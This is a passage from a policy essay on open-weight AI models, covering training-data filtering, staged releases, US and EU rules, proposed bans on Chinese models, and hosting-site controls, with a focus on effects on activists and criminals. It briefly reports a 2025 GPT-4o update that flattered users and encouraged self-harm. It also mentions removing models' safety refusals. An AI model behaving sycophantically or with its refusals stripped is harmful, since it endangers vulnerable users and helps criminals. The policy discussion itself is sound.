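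#### Would political knowledge survive?

A filter for virology may also remove some political history, though it should leave most of it alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it removed was a target. An article about how officials hid the early COVID outbreak in Wuhan, or a report on a government's chemical attack on its own people, could contain as many flagged words as a virology paper. Developers should therefore test a filtered model on questions about political events like these before releasing it.

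Because censors can use filtering too, developers who filter for safety should publish a list of the subjects they removed. Users could then tell a biosecurity measure from political censorship.

Filtering training data does little to prevent fraud or hacking, because they take much the same skills as honest writing and cyber-defence. For image models, removing abuse imagery may not be enough, because a model might combine what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. Removing all sexual imagery would be safer.

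Biologists would lose more than activists would from filtering a model's training data. A related technique concentrates dangerous knowledge in particular weights, which the developer can then remove. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this can produce two versions of a model, so the developer can give the complete one only to trusted users.

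### Publishing a weaker model and hosting the strongest

A company can keep its open models one version behind its newest, as Meta's releases show. In early September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would open the weights. In October, Meta opened the weights of the older version 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026).

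Hosting a model before releasing its weights gives the developer time to find and fix problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss, because people had downloaded their own copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss a month.

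Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers would choose how to release a model based on its level of risk. They could openly release the weights of a low-risk model right away. A model with tolerable risks would need safeguards and a restricted or gradual release, and developers would suspend the release of a model with unacceptable risks. This makes sense, but developers still judge their own models unless someone else sets the limits.

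#### How much would activists lose?

The loss depends on what they use AI for. The table compares the best open-weight score with the scores of two leading closed models, using figures from Amazon.

| Type of task | Best open-weight model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 89.0 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| Software engineering (Amazon's test) | 65.4 (Ergo) | 85.3 | 80.8 |
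| Very long tasks (Amazon's test) | 20.5 (Ergo) | 60.1 | 44.9 |

Amazon wrote the last two tests and has an interest in making Ergo look good, but even its figures show the closed models far ahead on long tasks. An activist who needs a report or a press release would lose almost nothing by using the best open model, but she would lose a lot if she wanted an agent to work alone on an app for many hours.

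An activist can't run the largest open models on a laptop. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on high-end Apple desktops. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 408 gigabytes of memory. If Meta had kept it closed, most activists could still have run the same models on their own machines as they can now.

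If developers stopped releasing large models openly, activists would indirectly lose private access to strong models, because encrypted services such as Maple depend on large open models. A company that keeps its best model closed should therefore offer it through encrypted inference. Activists could then use the strong model privately in normal times and a small one during an internet shutdown.

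Under this arrangement, criminals could remove the refusals only from the small model. That model would still be good enough to write scam scripts, and mid-tier open models were already good enough for the hacking campaigns of autumn 2026. The arrangement's main benefit is keeping new and more dangerous abilities, such as real help with pathogens, away from people who would remove the refusals.

The table shows what each option offers its users, whether they are activists or criminals.

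| Option | Reach | Privacy | Political openness | No safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted inference | Only with a circumvention tool where the state blocks it | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Depends on the model | Only if the operator offers an unfiltered model |
| Vetted access | Only while the VPN works and the company allows it | No, unless the service is also encrypted | Depends on the model | No, but the company can relax some of them |
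| Open weights after worst-case testing | Yes, once downloaded | Yes, unless someone gets into the device | Depends on the model | Yes, once someone removes them |
| Open weights with filtered training data | Yes, once downloaded | Yes, unless someone gets into the device | Depends on the model and the filter | Yes, once someone removes them, but the model lacks some dangerous knowledge |
| Small open model, strongest one hosted | Small model only | Small model, and the strongest if the company encrypts it | Depends on each model | Small model only, once someone removes them |

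## What can governments do about open and unfiltered models?

The United States and the European Union both let developers publish model weights. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks, whether or not the weights are public. The United States relies on voluntary reviews of such models, which so far exclude those with open weights. American officials have also considered banning Chinese models. A ban would affect activists far from the United States, because the main site for downloading models is American.

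### Leaving releases free and watching for danger

In July 2024 NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the government not to restrict the publication of model weights for now. It thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to collect evidence about open models, compare their risks with agreed thresholds, and act if a model crossed one.

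This approach works well for harms that grow slowly. If fraud rises after a release, officials can see it in crime reports and tighten the rules for later models. The approach is much less useful against pathogens, because people will have copied a dangerous model long before anyone traces an epidemic to it.

The Trump administration was at first even friendlier to open weights. Its AI plan supports open-source models, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI laws and policies. In May 2025 the administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, though the rule had exempted published weights.

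On 3 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a framework for testing advanced models before release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that the reviews are voluntary and that open-weight models are exempt, though officials told AI companies in August that they might include such models later.

The exemption seems the wrong way round, since nobody can withdraw published weights. It is easier to defend while open models are less capable than closed ones, because the government may already have reviewed a closed model of similar ability. But that closed model would still have working refusals and a developer who can monitor its users. A proper review of an open model requires removing its refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

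The administration has also kept the framework secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. Secrecy would be a much bigger problem if the reviews became compulsory, because human rights law requires restrictions on expression to have a precise and public legal basis.

### Duties above a threshold

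The EU's AI Act bases a developer's duties largely on how much computing went into training. The developer of an ordinary open-weight model must publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright, but is exempt from most of the paperwork. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and the exemption no longer applies. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

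A common estimate of the computing is:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). If Reflection trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure invented for this example, the formula gives about 4 × 10^24 calculations, less than half the threshold. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need about 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold. An efficient design can therefore keep a capable model outside the strictest duties, whether or not it is safe. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after someone notices the danger.

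The threshold also does not cover the people who make unfiltered models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that.

Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, compared rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain. They found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly. They proposed several tiers of openness, with a rigorous risk assessment determining each developer's tier.

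Tests of what a model can do are a better basis for restrictions than the amount of computing used to train it, because the harm depends on the model's abilities. The amount of computing is still useful for deciding which models to test, since a developer knows it before release. A government could require tests above a fairly low computing threshold and delay the release of only the models that fail, so activists would keep nearly all the models they use now.

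### The American dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days later, 25 companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), opposing "premature restrictions" on open weights. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which both sell such access, joined later. The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

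Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not affect criminals, who are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. He instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against Chinese companies that train models on the output of American ones, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

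The two sides disagree most about whether openness helps defenders. The signatories argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models. Amodei doubts that this holds for biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

Each side is probably right about a different danger. A company can use an open model to find the weaknesses hackers would exploit and fix many of them within days, but nobody can protect a whole population from a new virus that fast. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for fraud. For pathogens, a government would do better to act once tests show that a model could help someone cause an epidemic, rather than wait for one to happen.

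Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang helped write the letter, sells chips, and Zhou explains that the company gains when more people run open models on them.

#### How accurate is Gladstein's account?

Alex Gladstein, in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, credits Huang with leading Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face. That is broadly right, but Huang wrote on 3 September only that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company, for about $12.9 billion (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026).

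Gladstein's figure of more than 150 signatories is true but out of date, and it understates the letter's support. Google and OpenAI also signed, which is evidence against the claim that the top American AI companies oppose open weights, but a company can sign such a letter and still want limits on its competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models.

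### What would a ban look like?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on who the ban applies to.

| Rule | Effect on activists | Effect on criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies may not use certain models | Small, unless AI services drop those models to keep government customers | Almost none |
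| Businesses may not use them | Encrypted services in that country lose them | Almost none |
| Websites may not host them | Downloads become harder to find and to trust | Amateurs may give up, but determined offenders find copies |
| Developers need a licence to publish | No access to new models that the government refuses | The same, until a foreign developer publishes an equivalent |
| Nobody may possess them | Exiles living in that country risk prosecution | Small, since they already break the law |

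The United States has come closest to adopting the mildest rule. On 1 October 2026, two members of Congress introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Zhou also describes a section of the Senate's defence bill that would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Neither had become law by mid-October.

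The defence bill also covers "derivative models", such as a retrained Chinese model. This is sensible for security, because a renamed Qwen model is still Chinese. But the definition would probably cover a Qwen model even if outsiders had removed its political censorship. An encrypted service that wanted to sell to the Pentagon might drop such a model for all its users, including activists.

A stronger measure would be to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face trade restrictions. SiliconANGLE reports that this would in effect stop American companies from using the listed companies' models without a licence. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the government seemed certain to list some of them. According to Zhou, it had not done so by mid-October.

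Brookings compares such a ban to the American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars and have raised prices. It warns that bans also invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate.

Any rule that requires a licence before publication would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to classify because training produces them and nobody can read them like a program. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. Including them would also be wise for activists' sake, because a short deadline for officials and quick review by a judge would prevent a government from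 blocking a model by never answering the application.

### Why hosting sites matter most

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right "chokepoints". The controls can also be blunt. Khawam recounts that after the June order to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, the company switched those models off for all its customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

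No company can switch off downloaded weights, but most people get them from a few websites. Huang says Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that criminals would need either such a site or a cloud company's servers to use a dangerous open model, and that an American ban could apply to both.

This goes too far, because a criminal can also get a copy from a foreign site, a friend or a file-sharing network, as people did with Meta's leaked LLaMA in 2023, and run it at home. But the article's comparison with other bans that criminals evade is a good one. A rule can be worth having if it stops people who are only curious. This one would probably stop many teenagers from making fake nudes but do little to stop an experienced hacker.

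A hosting rule works best when it names particular files. A site can compute a fingerprint of each banned file and reject uploads that match. But compressing the model or slightly changing its weights changes the fingerprint, so the site would also have to read uploaders' descriptions of their models and test suspicious ones. Hugging Face hosts roughly 6,000 abliterated models, only about 0.2% of its total, so it could at least test the popular ones.

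#### What would activists lose?

Activists use the same site, so a removal order in Washington would also take a model away from an activist in Togo. She could look for a copy elsewhere, but an impostor might have altered it. She can check by comparing the file's fingerprint with the one the developer published, if she can find it. File-sharing networks also usually expose her internet address to the other people sharing the file.

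Sites afraid of heavy fines might also delete too much. They could remove every model called "uncensored", including Multiverse Computing's altered version of Qwen, which answers political questions but is meant to refuse harmful ones. A good rule would depend on what a model does in tests, not on its name, and would let uploaders appeal.

The worst rule for activists would require proof of identity to download a model. Hugging Face already lets developers ask for contact details before sharing some models. If a government required this for every model, the records would endanger dissidents, as a register modelled on Mill's would. Governments would do far less damage by removing a few dangerous files than by identifying everyone who downloads harmless ones.

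Huang promises that Hugging Face will keep supporting models "from every model builder". Nvidia may find that promise harder to keep than an independent Hugging Face would, because it needs the US government's permission to export its best chips and has more to lose in a dispute with it.

### Punishing the harm instead of the tool

A government can leave models alone and punish the crimes people commit with them. Fraud and hacking are already illegal almost everywhere, and a prosecutor doesn't need a new law to charge a fraudster who used Qwen. The difficulty is catching him, especially if he lives abroad.

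Abuse imagery is a harder test, because some older laws assumed that a photographer had abused a real child. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography that involved no real children. Prosecutors can still charge people over images of identifiable children and over obscene images. In 2024 they charged a Wisconsin man who had allegedly used Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to make thousands of images and sent some to a boy. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images at home, on constitutional grounds, but let the charges of making and distributing them stand. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

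The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Websites have to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law suits the school cases, where the offender is often a classmate the police can find and the victim mainly wants the picture gone. It does much less about dark web forums, whose operators ignore removal requests.

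Britain has gone further by also targeting some tools. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, would make it an offence to possess or distribute an AI model designed to generate child sexual abuse imagery, punishable by up to five years in prison. The models that the Internet Watch Foundation found on a dark web forum, adapted to depict particular victims, fit that description. The government later added a provision to let approved organisations test whether ordinary models can generate such imagery, since a tester who made an image could otherwise be committing a crime.

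The British approach seems right because a model adapted to make abuse images has no legitimate use, for activists or anyone else. Banning it also lets police act before the owner makes another image. The same reasoning would not justify banning every unfiltered language model, because these can also help security researchers or people organising a march.

Punishment alone is a poor answer to biological weapons, because a person willing to start an epidemic may not care about prison.

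### Paying for access

Governments can also fund beneficial uses of these models. The Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit financed by the US Congress, has supported Tor, Signal and VPNs that tens of millions of people use in restrictive states. It also pays specialists to check such tools for security flaws. Activists need similar help with AI, because few can tell whether an encrypted service or a downloaded app is safe.

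The cost looks manageable. At $20 a month, encrypted AI for 50,000 activists would cost $12 million a year, and the fund's budget was a little over $40 million in 2024. Local models could be even cheaper, because a government can pay once to remove a model's political censorship and test that the safety refusals remain, then let everyone use the result. With a VPN, each additional user adds to server costs.

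This plan is vulnerable because the fund can lose its own money. In March 2025, the agency that passes on that money cancelled the fund's grant after President Trump ordered the government to shrink. The agency withdrew the cancellation later that month, after the fund sued. A VPN company that loses its grant may have to cut off users within weeks, while a model already on a laptop would keep working. Users' access would therefore be more secure if public money produced open models and tools instead of only paying monthly bills, and more secure still if several governments shared the cost.

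The money would be best spent on improving models that millions of people already use, because police could treat an American-funded "freedom model" as evidence that anyone who has it works for a foreign power.

#### Do sanctions licences cover AI?

American sanctions generally stop companies from providing services to Iran, but the Treasury makes exceptions for communication. General License D-2, issued in September 2022 during protests there, covers services connected with online communication. The services it lists include social media, video calls, online learning and automated translation, but not AI chatbots.

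An AI translator therefore seems to be covered. A chatbot that answers legal questions or writes an app is less clearly covered, since its user may be communicating only with a machine. A cautious company will block Iranians rather than risk a penalty. The Treasury could remove that doubt by adding AI models to the list, which would barely weaken the sanctions.

In January 2021 GitHub, where programmers share code, announced that it had obtained an American licence to offer its full service in Iran. A similar licence could protect a site that lets Iranians download model weights. This would help ordinary Iranians more than state hackers, who can already get models through intermediaries.

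### Would restrictive states copy the restrictions?

Opponents of restrictions warn that dictators would use them as a precedent. NTIA considered a version of this argument, that American choices could prompt other states to restrict open systems and further divide the internet. But it warned that making model weights widely available could have this effect as well as restricting them. A government that fears American models may block them because they are easy to get.

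Restrictive states have seldom waited for democracies to set an example. China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, when no American law restricted open weights. But such states can still copy the wording of democratic laws and cite them as an excuse. In 2017 Russian lawmakers introduced a bill that borrowed heavily from Germany's new law on removing hate speech, though Russia lacked the independent courts that limit how Germany can apply its law.

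The risk that dictators will copy a law is more a reason to write it narrowly than to have no law. A dictator would gain little from copying a rule that delays models that fail a published test on pathogens, but he could gain a lot from one that requires a licence for every model or makes everyone who downloads one register. An American ban on Chinese models would also help Beijing's diplomats by letting China pose as the defender of open AI, even as its models avoid the subject of Tiananmen. Fortune notes that Xi Jinping already uses much the same language about openness as the American companies.

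### Would Chinese models fill the gap?

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. If the United States stopped its developers from publishing ordinary models, fraudsters could use Chinese ones just as well, since censorship of topics like Hong Kong doesn't matter for fraud, but activists would lose some of the alternatives to models shaped by the Chinese Communist Party. The Counterfactual calls China the leading distributor of models that "permanently circumvent" its own internet censorship, but this is only half true, because the downloaded models still contain much of that censorship.

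A ban on Chinese models would also hurt dissidents, because Hugging Face might have to remove the versions that outsiders have altered to answer political questions. Chinese sites would still offer the censored originals.

Chinese competition is a much weaker reason to publish the first model that could help a beginner make a pathogen. Leading Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, so withholding such a model would delay the danger by at least that long. Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general may delay the spread of open models but can't stop it. A few months might be enough to fix software, but vaccines and better disease surveillance take years.

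Amodei accepts that safety tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to some because an AI-made biological weapon would threaten it too. The Counterfactual would apply most of its proposed restrictions only if the government found an unacceptable risk. China's draft export controls, published in October, suggest that it may start withholding some models anyway. If it withholds its strongest ones, democracies can no longer assume that their own restraint is pointless.

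Democracies could also develop competing open models. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms business, which left customers dependent on one supplier's equipment. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. A publicly funded model that answers political questions but is trained without dangerous biology data would reduce that dependence. It would also give activists an alternative to Qwen while giving criminals little they can't already download.
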